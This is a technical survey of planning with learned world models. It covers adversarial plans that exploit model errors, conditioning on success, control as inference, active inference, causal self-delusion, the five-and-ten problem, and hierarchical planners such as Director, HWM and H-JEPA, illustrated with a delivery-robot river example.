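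Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, compare the results to *adversarial examples*, such as a pattern of coloured blocks that an image classifier confidently labels as a cat. They ran CEM with 300 sequences per round, kept the best 30 each time, and tested the plan in the simulator after every round. On Wall, a task that requires getting through a doorway, success peaked at 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling.

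Tian and colleagues define a planner's *adversarial rate* as the share of problems that it solves in some round but fails with its final plan. On Wall, the rate was 52%. They tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner, some with another sampling planner, MPPI. Seven had rates between 14% and 68%, and the other six were at most 8%.

Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to a mistake in the training data. In the images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the recorded positions showed it moving only one. The model therefore underestimated movement, and the planner chose actions that were too large. After they fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, success rose from 39% to 82%. The model's ordinary prediction error had looked normal despite the mistake.

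One proposed remedy is to penalise plans that lead to unfamiliar predicted states. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) does this by penalising latent states that a network trained on familiar ones can't reconstruct well. But a bad plan can also lead to familiar predicted states. When Tian and colleagues tested several novelty scores on Wall and a cube task, the best could distinguish a failing plan from a successful one only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Restricting actions to the range in the training data raised success on Wall to 52%, but lowered it on two other tasks.

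Their own remedy uses an inverse model to check whether a plan's actions match its predicted states. The world models they studied predict one state for every five actions. Moving left and then right can lead to the same place as moving right and then left, so the states can't reveal the individual actions. On these tasks, though, they do largely reveal the sum of the five. The inverse model estimates this sum from each pair of predicted states, and the planner adds a penalty when it differs from the sum in the plan:

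new cost = predicted cost + λ × average squared difference

When the world model wrongly rates a bad plan above a good one, the planner will still choose the good plan if the bad plan's penalty is higher by more than the gap in ratings. Adding the penalty raised success on Wall from 39% to 76% without retraining the world model, and it increased planning time by at most 3.1% on the tasks where Tian and colleagues measured it.

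Replanning also helps because it lets the agent recover from a bad plan. On Wall, the standard setup stops each search after 10 rounds, before the plans get worse, and CEM solved 88% of problems by its second plan. The check barely changed that result (89%), but on the cube task it raised success with replanning from 70% to 81%.

The check isn't worth adding to every planner. It brought no significant improvement in any of the six combinations with low adversarial rates, and in one of them success fell from 67% to 52%. Tian and colleagues recommend first measuring the adversarial rate on about 50 separate problems, which requires a simulator or another safe way to try plans that may fail.

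## Keeping desired outcomes out of predictions

A planner that lets its goal influence its predictions can overrate its plans, even if its world model is perfect. The mistake is easy to make because several methods of choosing actions start by assuming that the agent will reach its goal.

### Conditioning on success

*Conditioning on success* means assuming the agent reaches its goal and asking which actions would then be likely. Bayes' theorem gives the answer:

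P(a | s, success) = P(a | s) × P(success | s, a) / P(success | s)

Here P(a | s) is how often the agent took action a in state s in the past. Suppose the bridge is up, and on past trips that started this way the robot used both routes equally often. The bridge route succeeded 64% of the time and the tunnel 75%, so 69.5% of all these trips succeeded. The chance that a successful trip used the bridge is

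0.5 × 0.64 / 0.695 = 0.46

A robot that chooses its route with these probabilities takes the bridge 46% of the time and succeeds on 69.9% of trips. It would succeed on 75% if it always took the tunnel.

The successful bridge trips were partly lucky. A raised bridge comes down by the next step 40% of the time, but on those trips it did so 62.5% of the time. The robot can copy the choices made on those trips, but doing so won't make the bridge come down more often.

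Past habits also affect the result. If the robot had used the bridge on 90% of past trips, conditioning on success would give the bridge a probability of 88%. A robot that always took the most likely action would then never use the tunnel.

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that exact conditioning on success never lowers the success rate, though it may barely raise it. For a single decision, the improvement is

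(new rate − old rate) / old rate = (standard deviation of the actions' success rates / their mean)²

The standard deviation and mean are weighted by how often the agent took each action. For the robot, the squared ratio of standard deviation to mean is (0.055 / 0.695)², or 0.6%. In longer tasks, the formula gives a minimum improvement. The robot could also repeat the procedure, using each new policy to produce the next log, but it would need 29 rounds to reduce its use of the bridge below 1%.

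### Dichotomy of Control

Conditioning on a high reward can be worse than conditioning on success. The *Decision Transformer* system learns to predict the next action from what has happened so far and the total reward the agent went on to receive. To use it, a designer sets that total to a high value. *Dichotomy of Control* (Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where one action yields 100 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing, while another always yields 10. Only the first action ever yields 100, so when the total is set to 100, the agent always chooses it. Its average reward is 1, though the other action would have given it 10 every time. *You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) describes a gambling task where this approach fails even with infinite data.

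Yang and colleagues replace the total reward with a code z, which a network computes from the later part of each recorded trip. The policy learns to predict actions from z and the history so far. The code may contain information about the agent's later choices, but it must satisfy two constraints at every step:

I(r; z | history, s, a) = 0

I(s′; z | history, s, a) = 0

Once the history, present state and action are known, z must not help predict the reward r or the next state s′. In the river example, z can record that the robot took the tunnel but not that the trip succeeded. Success on a tunnel trip reveals that the tunnel was clear, which is 0.81 bits of information about something the robot can't control. Similarly, z can't record that the robot waited at the bridge if the robot waits only when the bridge is up.

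Some earlier methods limited the total amount of information in z, without distinguishing the agent's choices from luck. Yang and colleagues argue that no setting of this limit works well, because a tight limit removes information about the agent's choices and a loose one lets in information about luck.

Their own system, DoC, replaces the exact constraints with a penalty. It estimates this penalty by training another network to predict rewards and next states using z. It also learns V(z), the average total reward of trips with code z. To act, it samples many codes, picks the one with the highest V(z), and follows the policy for that code. If the codes recorded only the robot's route, V would be 0.64 for the bridge and 0.75 for the tunnel, so the robot would always take the tunnel.

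Yang and colleagues prove that DoC's policies are *consistent*, meaning that V(z) equals the average reward the agent gets by following the policy for z. The probability of a recorded trip, given z, is the product of the probabilities of its actions, rewards and next states. The policy reproduces the action probabilities. The constraints ensure that the reward and next-state probabilities don't depend on z, so they match the real environment. The policy therefore produces the same distribution of trips as the log has for that z.

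The proof assumes that the constraints hold exactly, that training introduces no errors, and that the log's transition probabilities match the environment's. A driver who reacted to boats that aren't in the log would violate the last assumption. Consistency also doesn't guarantee a good policy. If every trip had the same code, the constraints would hold, but the robot would just imitate its log and succeed 69.5% of the time.

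In the first experiment, an agent chose between two options that each gave a reward of 1 or 0. The better option gave a reward of 1 with probability 1 − p, but the agent had chosen it in only a fraction p of the 1,000 recorded trials. With p = 0.1, the better option was chosen 10% of the time and succeeded 90% of the time, while the other was chosen 90% of the time and succeeded 10% of the time, so each produced half the successes. An agent that conditions on success therefore chooses each option half the time and gets an average reward of 0.5, instead of the 0.9 it would get by always choosing the better one. DoC came close to the best possible average for every p tested, from 0.1 to 0.5.

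In the second, an agent walked across a slippery frozen lake, sometimes sliding to one side of its intended direction. The researchers recorded 100 trips of 100 steps, using a policy that had achieved an average return of 0.7, and replaced some of its actions with random ones. When 30% of actions were random, DoC, Decision Transformer and a method that limits the total information in z did about equally well. At 50%, DoC did best at every level of slipperiness. At 70%, the other two did hardly better than plain imitation, while DoC still learned reasonable policies.

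Yang and colleagues also added noise to simulated movement tasks. DoC and the method that limits total information generally beat Decision Transformer, and DoC's advantage was clearest on the harder tasks, such as controlling a humanoid body. DoC still can't combine the good parts of different recorded trips into a better one.

Russo later explained the failure with high rewards as a mismatch between what counts as success and what the agent should maximise. In the example with rewards of 100 and 10, a designer could label each trip a success with probability equal to its reward divided by 100. Each action's chance of success is then proportional to its average reward, so the guarantee applies. If the log contains both actions equally often, an agent that conditions on success chooses the certain reward of 10 with probability 10/11, which raises the average reward from 5.5 to 9.2.

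Counting only rewards above some threshold as successes can speed up improvement or reverse it. Russo simulated a choice among 100 options, of which 99 had volatile rewards averaging 0.5 and one had steady rewards averaging 0.9. Moderately high thresholds helped because the steady option usually passed them and the others often didn't. Very high thresholds favoured the volatile options, which occasionally gave higher rewards. Russo's analysis helps a designer choose what to condition on, whereas DoC is meant to learn this.

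### Control as inference

*Control as inference* extends conditioning on success to tasks with any rewards. Sergey Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, derives it by adding a yes-or-no variable O to every step, which represents whether that step was "optimal":

P(O = 1 | s, a) = exp(r(s, a))

The rewards must be zero or negative to make this a probability, but subtracting a constant from all of them is enough to ensure that. Suppose the agent has no prior preference between actions. Conditioning on O = 1 at every step then gives each possible trip a probability proportional to

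P(s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × P(s₃ | s₂, a₂) × … × exp(total reward)

If every action has a certain result, the most probable trip from a given start is the one with the highest total reward, so this works as a planning method. If results are random, conditioning also changes the transition probabilities. By Bayes' theorem,

P(s′ | s, a, optimal) = P(s′ | s, a) × P(optimal from s′ on) / P(optimal from s′ on, averaged over s′)

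Consider the delivery where a robot that fails at the bridge is stranded, at a cost of 2. Subtracting 1 from each score gives 0 for a delivered parcel, −1 for a blocked tunnel and −3 for a stranded robot. To keep the calculation short, treat each route as a single action. If the bridge starts down, taking it really strands the robot 12% of the time, but conditioning reduces this to

0.12 × e⁻³ / (0.88 + 0.12 × e⁻³) = 0.7%

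It also reduces the chance of a blocked tunnel from 25% to 11%. The planner has treated the bad outcomes as if it could mostly choose to avoid them.

The error also affects how the planner values an action. Let V(s) be the logarithm of the probability that everything from state s on is optimal. The corresponding value of an action is

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[exp(V(s′))]

Levine calls this optimistic because one very good outcome can dominate the average even when bad ones are likely. The repair is to hold the transition probabilities fixed. Instead of using the conditioned distribution itself, the planner looks for the closest distribution it can produce by changing only its policy. "Closest" means having the smallest KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. The transition probabilities cancel from this measure, leaving the planner to maximise

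expected total reward + expected entropy of the policy

The entropy measures how random the policy's choices are. The value of an action becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[V(s′)]

This averages over what the agent can't control. The two formulas rank the routes differently:

| Route when the bridge starts down | Value with conditioned transitions | Value with fixed transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | −0.12 | −0.36 |
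| Tunnel | −0.17 | −0.25 |

With fixed transitions, the planner correctly rates the tunnel higher. But it takes the tunnel only 53% of the time, because its objective also favors randomness. Multiplying all the rewards by 50 makes randomness matter less and raises that share to 99.6%.

### Active inference

*Active inference*, a theory from neuroscience, represents an agent's preferences as expectations. It is based on the free-energy principle, which describes living things as minimising *variational free energy*, an upper bound on surprise. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the agent's model assigned to an observation.

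An active inference agent that wants its parcel delivered has a second distribution, p̃(o), which gives a high probability to observing a delivered parcel. To choose a policy π, it minimises *expected free energy*. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, write this for one future step as

G(π) = −E[ln p̃(o)] − E[KL(Q(x | o) ‖ Q(x | π))]

The first term is the average surprise of the observations under the agent's preferences, so it is large for policies likely to produce unwelcome results. The second is the expected *information gain*, which is the average change from the agent's prediction of the hidden state x, Q(x | π), to its revised belief after an observation, Q(x | o). Information gain has a minus sign, so minimising G encourages the agent to learn.

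The averages use the agent's ordinary predictions, not its preferences. If we treat ln p̃(o) as the reward, the first term is the negative expected reward, as in the repaired version of control as inference. A goal can therefore be written as an expectation without making the agent predict that a raised bridge will come down.

It can still distort the choice. Suppose the agent's preferences give a delivered parcel a probability of 0.9, and the hidden state is whether the parcel arrived, which the agent will observe. The bridge is up, and a ferry that always delivers on time is also available.

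| Route | Expected surprise | Information gain | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 0.896 | 0.653 | 0.243 |
| Tunnel | 0.655 | 0.562 | 0.092 |
| Ferry | 0.105 | 0 | 0.105 |

The agent prefers the tunnel to the ferry because G now measures how far each route's success rate is from 0.9. Raising the preference for delivery to 0.99 puts the ferry first, so the designer has to choose this number carefully.

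Information gain also doesn't distinguish the drawbridge from a distractor. Suppose the robot hasn't looked at either the bridge or the screen, and its model treats both as hidden states. Looking at the bridge gains 0.64 units of information, while looking at the screen gains 2.08 if it is equally likely to show any of eight advertisements. The bridge is more useful for choosing a route, but that benefit appears only in the first term, at later steps.

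Defenders value expected free energy because it combines goal-seeking and exploration. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) describes it as a fairly universal objective, with terms that also appear in experimental design and control as inference. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) presents planning as inference about paths, in which the agent works out what would happen under each plausible policy, then uses those beliefs to score the policies.

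The usual argument for the formula starts from the claim that agents minimise free energy. An agent that didn't expect to choose policies that minimise its future free energy would contradict this claim. The agent can't know its future observations, so it has to minimise an expected value.

Millidge and colleagues object that this argument leads to a different formula. They extend free energy to the future in what they consider the natural way and compare the two:

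free energy of the future = E[ln Q(x | o) − ln p̃(o, x)]

expected free energy = E[ln Q(x | π) − ln p̃(o, x)]

The first contains the belief after the observation, as ordinary free energy does, while the second contains the prediction before it. They differ by the information gain. Millidge and colleagues show that an agent minimising the first would explore as little as possible. They conclude that an agent minimising expected free energy explores because the formula includes a term for exploration, not because exploration follows from minimising free energy.

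They accept that information gain is useful. Their alternative keeps an accurate model of what will happen separate from a model of what the agent wants, and minimises the KL divergence between them. This gives the agent the same drive to gain information and has a clearer justification, although it gives the same ranking as expected free energy in the ferry example.

*A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021) describes another defence, which derives expected free energy from the way a system settles into a steady state. Millidge and colleagues reply that the thermodynamic quantity the derivation starts from still has to be justified. *Deconstructing deep active inference* (2023) points out that without a link between expected and ordinary free energy, minimising the first doesn't show that an agent minimises the second.

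Champion (*Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, 2024) tried to derive four common versions of the formula from a single definition. Only two versions followed when the definition had a known justification, and neither was the version above, which separates preferences from information gain. The formula may still be a useful objective, but the claim that agents must minimise it is weakly supported.

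### Mistaking one's own actions for evidence

An agent can also misjudge its prospects by treating its own action as evidence about the world. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records that include the expert's choices and their results, but not what the expert knew.

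The model correctly predicts that the expert will open each box half the time and always find the prize. If the model then chooses a box itself, it still predicts with certainty that it will find the prize, although its real chance is one half. It treats its own choice as evidence of where the prize is, when only the expert's choice was. Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*.

The remedy is to treat the agent's action as an *intervention*, written do(a). This removes the influence of earlier causes on the action but keeps the action's influence on what follows:

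P(prize in box 1 | open box 1) = 1

P(prize in box 1 | do(open box 1)) = 0.5

The calculation requires knowing what causes what. If the prize were placed in whichever box the agent chose, the second probability would also be 1. Similarly, a robot that calls the bridge keeper should consider the bridge more likely to come down, because the call can cause that.

Self-delusion can persist even when the evidence is against it. In another example, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the rest pay out 25% of the time. An expert chooses the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. A model imitating this expert starts with a 20% belief that machine 3 is the best, then plays it and wins nothing. Its belief rises to 33% if it treats its own choice as evidence, but falls to 8% if it treats the choice as an intervention.

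Ortega and colleagues ran each version three times for 20 rounds. When the agent treated its choices as evidence, it settled mostly on a wrong machine in two runs, and in one of these it played machine 3 in 19 of the 20 rounds. When it treated them as interventions, it ended up mostly playing the best machine in all three runs.

Ortega and colleagues apply the same analysis to planning for a goal. If an agent chooses its action by assuming it will reach its goal, it can draw false conclusions about facts it hasn't observed. For example, a robot that assumes it will get through the tunnel will conclude that the tunnel is clear.

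They also apply it to language models, where the model's words are actions and the user's words are observations. A model that invents a menu item and then treats its own sentence as evidence may keep repeating the mistake after the user corrects it. The effect should be small if the observations reveal the relevant hidden facts, because the model's own actions then add little evidence.

An agent can learn the correct treatment if an expert is available during training. The expert shows what they would do in each situation the agent reaches. Training adjusts the agent's action probabilities towards that choice, and scores its predictions of observations against what actually happened. Recorded demonstrations alone aren't enough in general, because they don't show what the expert would do after the agent makes a different choice.

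### The five-and-ten problem

Interventions are harder to define for an agent that can predict its own choice. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) discusses an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. If the agent knows its own program well enough to be certain that it will take the $5, the probability of any result given that it takes the $10 is 0/0, so it can't use conditioning to predict what would happen if it took the $10.

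Logical reasoning can lead to a worse result. Suppose the agent can take $5 or $10, and searches for proofs about what it would get from each choice. It takes the $5 if it proves that this pays more, and otherwise takes the $10. One sentence it could try to prove is "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0".

1. If the sentence has a proof, an agent that searches long enough finds it and takes the $5.
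2. The first half of the sentence is then true. The second half is also true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
3. So a proof of the sentence would make it true, and the agent can prove this fact.
4. Löb's theorem states that if one can prove that a proof of a sentence would make it true, one can prove the sentence. The proof therefore exists, and the agent takes the $5.

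The agent's reasoning is valid, but the second half of the sentence is true only because the agent doesn't take the $10, so it doesn't help predict what taking the $10 would cause.

Making the agent slightly uncertain about its choice removes the division by zero but may not fix the problem. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) considers an agent that would take the best action only if cosmic rays hit it. Suppose the robot always takes the tunnel unless its circuits are damaged, and a damaged robot that goes to the bridge gets across 5% of the time. Conditioning on going to the bridge then gives a 5% chance of success, but a working robot would have an 88% chance if the bridge was down at the start.

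The agent could instead occasionally try each action at random, at times it cannot predict. This lets it learn what the actions cause, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that an unpredictable action can have different results from the same action taken regularly. For example, an employer who can read the agent's program might overlook a single random theft but would not hire an agent that planned to steal.

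The delivery robot avoids the five-and-ten problem because its designers separated its actions from its world model. As Ortega and colleagues explain, reinforcement learning normally treats an action as an input that selects a set of probabilities, not as an event to predict. The robot's model gives the bridge route an 88% chance of success when the bridge starts down, even if the robot is certain to take the tunnel.

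An agent that models itself as part of the world has no built-in line between what it can affect and what it cannot, and intervening on its own action doesn't settle where to draw one. Suppose two delivery robots run the same program and face the same situation. If one robot evaluates the tunnel by intervening only on its own action, it treats the other robot's choice as fixed, even though both will choose the same way. Demski and Garrabrant ask whether such an agent should reason as if its decision determines what both robots do, and they leave the question open.

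## Arranging goals and predictions in levels

In the examples so far, "go to the bridge" has been a single action, but a real robot has to adjust its steering many times to get there. If it can steer left, right or straight ahead, there are about 10⁹⁵ possible sequences of 200 adjustments, far too many to compare. Designers therefore often divide a planner into levels. An upper level chooses a route and passes each part of it down as a subgoal, and a lower level works out the movements. The lower level also has to send information back up, because events on the way can change what the upper level should expect.

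### Commands down, reports up

*Hierarchical Control*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, describes a delivery robot with three layers of control. The top layer keeps a list of named places to visit. It looks up the coordinates of the next place and sends them to the middle layer with a limit of 200 steps. The middle layer heads for those coordinates, turning left whenever a whisker sensor touches an obstacle, and reports whether the robot has arrived. The bottom layer sets the steering and reports the robot's position, direction and sensor state.

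Each layer uses its own memory, the reports from below and the commands from above to update its memory, send a command down and send a report up. To each layer, the layers below are a "virtual body". The top layer's virtual body heads for whatever coordinates it receives, but doesn't always get there. The top layer doesn't represent wheels or obstacles.

What counts as controllable therefore depends on the level:

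| | Upper level | Lower level |
|---|---|---|
| Route | Chooses it | Takes it as given |
| Drawbridge | Part of the chance that a route fails | Something to watch and wait for |
| Steering | Not represented | Chooses it |

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Targeted Causal Interventions* (2025) measures this kind of control by probability, calling a subgoal (1 − ε)-controllable if the agent has a policy that achieves it with probability at least 1 − ε. When the bridge starts down, reaching the far bank is 0.88-controllable, whereas in a Cartesian frame it isn't controllable at all. The upper level can also control more as the lower level learns. In the paper's example, a player gathering resources in a game starts with the ones he knows how to get, then uses them to find out which others he can now get.

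Suppose the upper level chooses the bridge while it is down, expecting the robot to get across with probability 0.88. When the robot arrives, the bridge has gone up. The lower level reports this, and the expectation falls to 0.40. If the bridge had still been down, the expectation would have risen to 1. The original 0.88 already accounted for both cases, so the drop is no reason to change the model.

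The report is useful if the upper level can still act on it. Suppose the depot has a van that can always deliver a duplicate parcel on time, at a cost of half the delivery's value. The van isn't worth sending when the chance of on-time delivery is 0.88, but it becomes worthwhile if a report lowers that chance to 0.40. Sending the van only after such a report raises the expected value of the trip from 0.88 to 0.90. A report of "not arrived" at step 3 would come too late for the van to help.

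The textbook's top layer is too simple to use such a report. It moves on to the next place on its list whether the robot has arrived or run out of time. In the river example, it would send a robot stuck on the near bank to an address on the far bank.

### Options

To choose between subgoals, the upper level has to predict where each one leads. Reinforcement learning usually does this with *options*, which Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced in 1999. An option is a way of behaving for a while. The bridge route could be an option like this:

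- Start condition: the robot is at its starting place with three steps left.
- Policy: go to the bridge, wait while it is up, and cross when it is down.
- Stopping condition: the robot is across or out of time.

An option also needs a model of its results. Sutton, Machado and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use a model with two parts. One is r(s, o), the expected discounted reward while option o runs from state s. The other gives the chance of stopping in each state, with later stops counting for less:

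p(s′ | s, o) = Σ γᵗ × P(o stops in s′ after t steps | s), for t = 1, 2, 3, …

A planner can then treat a whole route like one action:

V(s) = max over o of [r(s, o) + Σ p(s′ | s, o) × V(s′)]

An ordinary action is an option that always stops after one step, so the planner can use ordinary actions and longer options in the same calculation. The jumpy world models of Farebrother and colleagues apply a similar idea to ready-made policies.

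When an agent learns its own options, it may produce several that behave almost identically. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls this *option collapse*. One remedy is a small penalty for stopping an option, which encourages the agent to learn options that last long enough to be distinct.

### When a subgoal leaves something out

Suppose the robot has to deliver the parcel to a customer after crossing. It arrives in time with probability 0.9 if it crosses by step 2, and 0.5 if it crosses at step 3. The bridge is up at the start.

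| Route | Across at step 2 | Across at step 3 | Across by step 3 | Reaches the customer in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.48 |
| Tunnel | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.375 |

If the upper level passes down the subgoal "be across by step 3" and leaves the route to the lower level, the lower level takes the tunnel. This is the best plan for the subgoal, but the robot misses 105 more customers per thousand than it would by taking the bridge. The tunnel would be the right choice only if crossing at step 3 gave at least a 0.71 chance of reaching the customer.

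The upper level could instead pass down values of 0.9 for crossing at step 2 and 0.5 for crossing at step 3. It could also choose the route itself, using option models that include the arrival time, without simulating each outcome separately. If a model predicts the averages in the table, 0.40 and 0.24 for the bridge, multiplying them by 0.9 and 0.5 and adding the results gives exactly 0.48. Sutton and colleagues point out that averages lose nothing when the value is a weighted sum of the features the model predicts, unlike in the earlier example, where averaging two positions of a drawbridge misled the planner.

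Their paper has a similar example with two rooms joined by a hallway. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the far room, but loses 1 for every step in a patch of floor between its start and the hallway. The option built from the seemingly sensible subgoal "Reach the hallway as fast as possible" goes straight through the patch. Planning with this option was slower than planning with single steps alone, although it eventually found the best policy.

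The fix is a *reward-respecting* subtask. The option's score includes the main task's rewards along the way, the estimated value of the place where it stops, and a bonus for stopping in the hallway. This option goes around the patch, and planning with it was much faster. Planning was fast with the bonus setting at 1 or 10, but at 100 the option went back to taking the shortest path.

The bonus also keeps the subtask different from the main task. Without it, the lower level would solve the original problem again, and the option would probably add nothing new. A subgoal therefore has to leave out part of the upper goal to be useful, and the designer has to make sure that part isn't important.

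### Managers and workers

In *feudal* reinforcement learning, which Peter Dayan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 1992, a manager sets tasks for a worker and rewards it for completing them, even if they don't help with the overall goal. So the worker can learn to follow instructions before the manager learns to give good ones. But a worker trained this way on the riverbank would have no reason to avoid the tunnel, because its reward wouldn't depend on the customer.

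*Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to camera images in a system called Director. Director learns a world model whose latent states have 1,024 numbers, too many for a manager to choose one by one. Another network therefore compresses each latent state into eight symbols with eight possible values each. Every eight steps, the manager picks a set of symbols, and a decoder turns it into a latent state for the worker to reach. The manager and the worker both learn from rollouts of the world model.

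The worker's reward for reaching latent state s when the goal is g is

(g · s) / m², where m is the larger of the lengths of g and s

The reward is 1 when s and g are identical. If s points in the same direction as g but is half as long, the reward is 0.5. Ignoring length would have encouraged the worker to keep s near the origin, where a small movement can point it in any direction.

The manager maximises the task reward plus a smaller bonus for reaching states that the compressing network reconstructs badly, which tend to be new ones. It often learns to choose the most distant goals the worker can reach.

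Hafner and colleagues tested Director on a simulated four-legged robot that had to find its way through mazes using its own camera and received a reward only at the goal. Director solved all four mazes, while DreamerV2, which has no levels, solved only the smallest. The researchers could also decode the manager's goals into images. In one maze, the manager first set a purple wall in the middle as the goal, then the reward object.

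Also giving the worker some of the task reward improved performance further. This fits the two-room example, since a worker that receives only its subgoal can't detect what the subgoal leaves out. Hafner and colleagues still left the task reward out of the main version, to show that the manager's goals were enough to direct the worker. Earlier systems had given the worker the task reward too, which made it hard to tell whether their managers contributed anything.

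### Planning at several time scales

Director stores what it learns in policies, so a new task requires more training. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) introduced HWM, which instead searches for a new plan at each level. One world model predicts the result of each short action, and another predicts the result of a *macro-action*, a short code for a series of actions. On a real robot arm, the code has four numbers.

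The upper planner searches for macro-actions whose final predicted state is close to the latent state of a goal image. The first state predicted along the way becomes the subgoal, and the lower planner searches for actions that reach it. Both levels plan again as new images arrive. These are some of the success rates:

| Task | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up and placing a cup, real arm | 0% | 70% |
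| Picking up and placing a box, real arm | 0% | 60% |
| Opening and closing drawers, real arm | 30% | 70% |
| PushT, goal 25 steps away | 84% | 89% |
| PushT, goal 75 steps away | 17% | 61% |
| Unfamiliar mazes, farthest goals | 44% | 83% |

Distance to a goal image is a poor guide when the arm first has to move away from its target, but subgoals let the arm make the detour in stages. Longer steps also help with longer forecasts. The lower model was more accurate up to a second ahead, but the upper model was more accurate beyond 1.5 seconds, because it needed one prediction where the lower model might need 16.

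HWM uses the same latent space at both levels, so its subgoals specify details that don't matter to the upper level. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) gives each level its own encoder and latent space. Each level's steps are twice as long as those of the level below. A lower level checks its plan by passing its predicted state through the upper level's encoder and comparing the result with the subgoal. A subgoal can therefore specify where a four-legged robot should be without specifying the position of its legs.

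They tested the system in a maze with such a robot. It succeeded 18% of the time with one level, 39% with two, 73% with three and 63% with four. A three-level version whose levels shared one latent space, as in HWM, succeeded only a little over half as often as the full three-level system. A version that planned on one level but measured distance to the goal in the top level's latent space succeeded 22% of the time. Most of the gain therefore came from combining subgoals with separate latent spaces.

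More levels don't always help. On PushT, the three-level model performed poorly, probably because the recordings were short. Longer steps need longer clips, so it could train on only 58% of the transitions available to the single-level model.

H-JEPA's upper levels discard what they can't predict far ahead. In a task with four rooms, a second object moved smoothly but sometimes jumped to a random place. The lowest level represented this object's position accurately, but higher levels increasingly lost it while keeping the agent's position.

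This helped because the object was irrelevant to the goal, but the drawbridge is relevant. Four steps from now, it will be down with probability 0.675 if it is down now and 0.650 if it is up. An upper level that predicted only the bridge's position four steps ahead would therefore barely improve its predictions by retaining the present position, although the robot needs that information to choose a route. Predicting whether the robot gets across would encourage the encoder to retain it, but the simulated tasks had no uncontrollable variable that mattered in this way.

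On DROID, a collection of real robot recordings, training for predictability led the encoder to keep information about the background and discard information about the robot's arm, because the background differed between recordings but changed little within each one. The resulting plans were no better than not moving. Zhang and colleagues fixed this by adding an inverse model at each level. They measured how closely plans followed an expert's path in recorded data, and have not yet tested the system on a physical robot.

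A planner can use one model for several time scales. *Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning* (2026) uses one latent space in which a single action can move the state only a short distance, while a subgoal that takes longer moves it farther. The planner can predict the result of a subgoal in one calculation, without simulating the individual actions.

### Subgoals the lower level can't reach

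Adding an upper level can also make a planner worse. Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, added one to LeWM without retraining the original model. On PushT, the success rates were:

| Planner | Goal 25 steps away | Goal 50 steps away | Goal 75 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, one level | 94.0% | 52.7% | 18.0% |
| Two levels, unrestricted search | 89.3% | 38.7% | 15.3% |
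| Two levels, restricted search, replanning | not reported | 48.7% | 32.7% |
| Two levels, restricted search, fixed subgoals | not reported | 64.0% | 22.0% |

These are the best settings the researchers found for each planner and distance. To locate the problem, they replaced the upper planner's subgoals with states from successful recordings. At 50 steps, success rose to 73.3%, so the lower level could often reach a good subgoal when given one.

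The upper planner's search was choosing bad subgoals. The squared errors of its two predicted states were 0.081 and 0.216 with macro-actions from the recordings, and 0.347 and 0.011 with macro-actions chosen by the search. The search made the predicted final state match the goal closely, but through an intermediate state that was a poor target for the lower level. Tian and colleagues found the same kind of error in longer searches, but here the lower level was given the bad intermediate state as its target.

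Restricting the search to macro-actions similar to recorded ones reduced the problem. At 50 steps, choosing a series of subgoals once and following them in order worked best. At 75 steps, choosing new subgoals along the way worked better, presumably because the original ones had become less reliable. Caselli and colleagues caution against drawing a general conclusion about levels from this, since HWM did much better on PushT with a larger model.

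The upper level can also learn from the lower level's failures:

- HIRO, a method described in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, corrects old records. As the worker learns, it responds differently to the same subgoal, which makes the manager's past experience misleading. HIRO replaces each recorded subgoal with one that would make the current worker likely to do what the earlier worker actually did.
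- *Strict Subgoal Execution* (2025) counts an attempt as a success only if the agent gets within a set distance of the subgoal. The upper level learns from both kinds of attempt where its reliable subgoals end. This alone can make it too cautious, so a separate policy keeps exploring.
- *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (2026) trains the two levels on each other's results. It lets the lower level attempt the upper level's plans and keeps the successful attempts. The upper level then learns to propose subgoals the lower one has reached, and the lower one learns to follow the upper one's plans.

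An agent that keeps only successful attempts could again overestimate how often luck will help it, since a raised bridge comes down more often on successful trips than across all trips. The upper level therefore has to count failed attempts when it estimates whether it can rely on a subgoal.

HWM lacks even this kind of feedback while planning. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* lists this as a limitation and suggests letting the lower planner's results influence the choice of subgoal. In the river example, the lower level could return its chances of crossing at each step before the upper level commits to a route.

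### Contexts

*Hierarchical planning*, an essay in agent foundations, uses levels to describe how people plan. It defines a *context agent*, which has a collection of small models called contexts, each with its own states and actions. Choosing an action in one context usually opens another context and gives it a goal. For example, "go to the store" is an action when someone is planning how to get groceries, but it becomes the goal when they work out how to get there.

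The agent keeps choosing actions and changing contexts until it reaches something it can do directly, such as moving a muscle. It then observes the result and starts again from the top context. A robot that planned this way would reconsider its route after every movement, so information about the bridge would reach the top context even without a special report.

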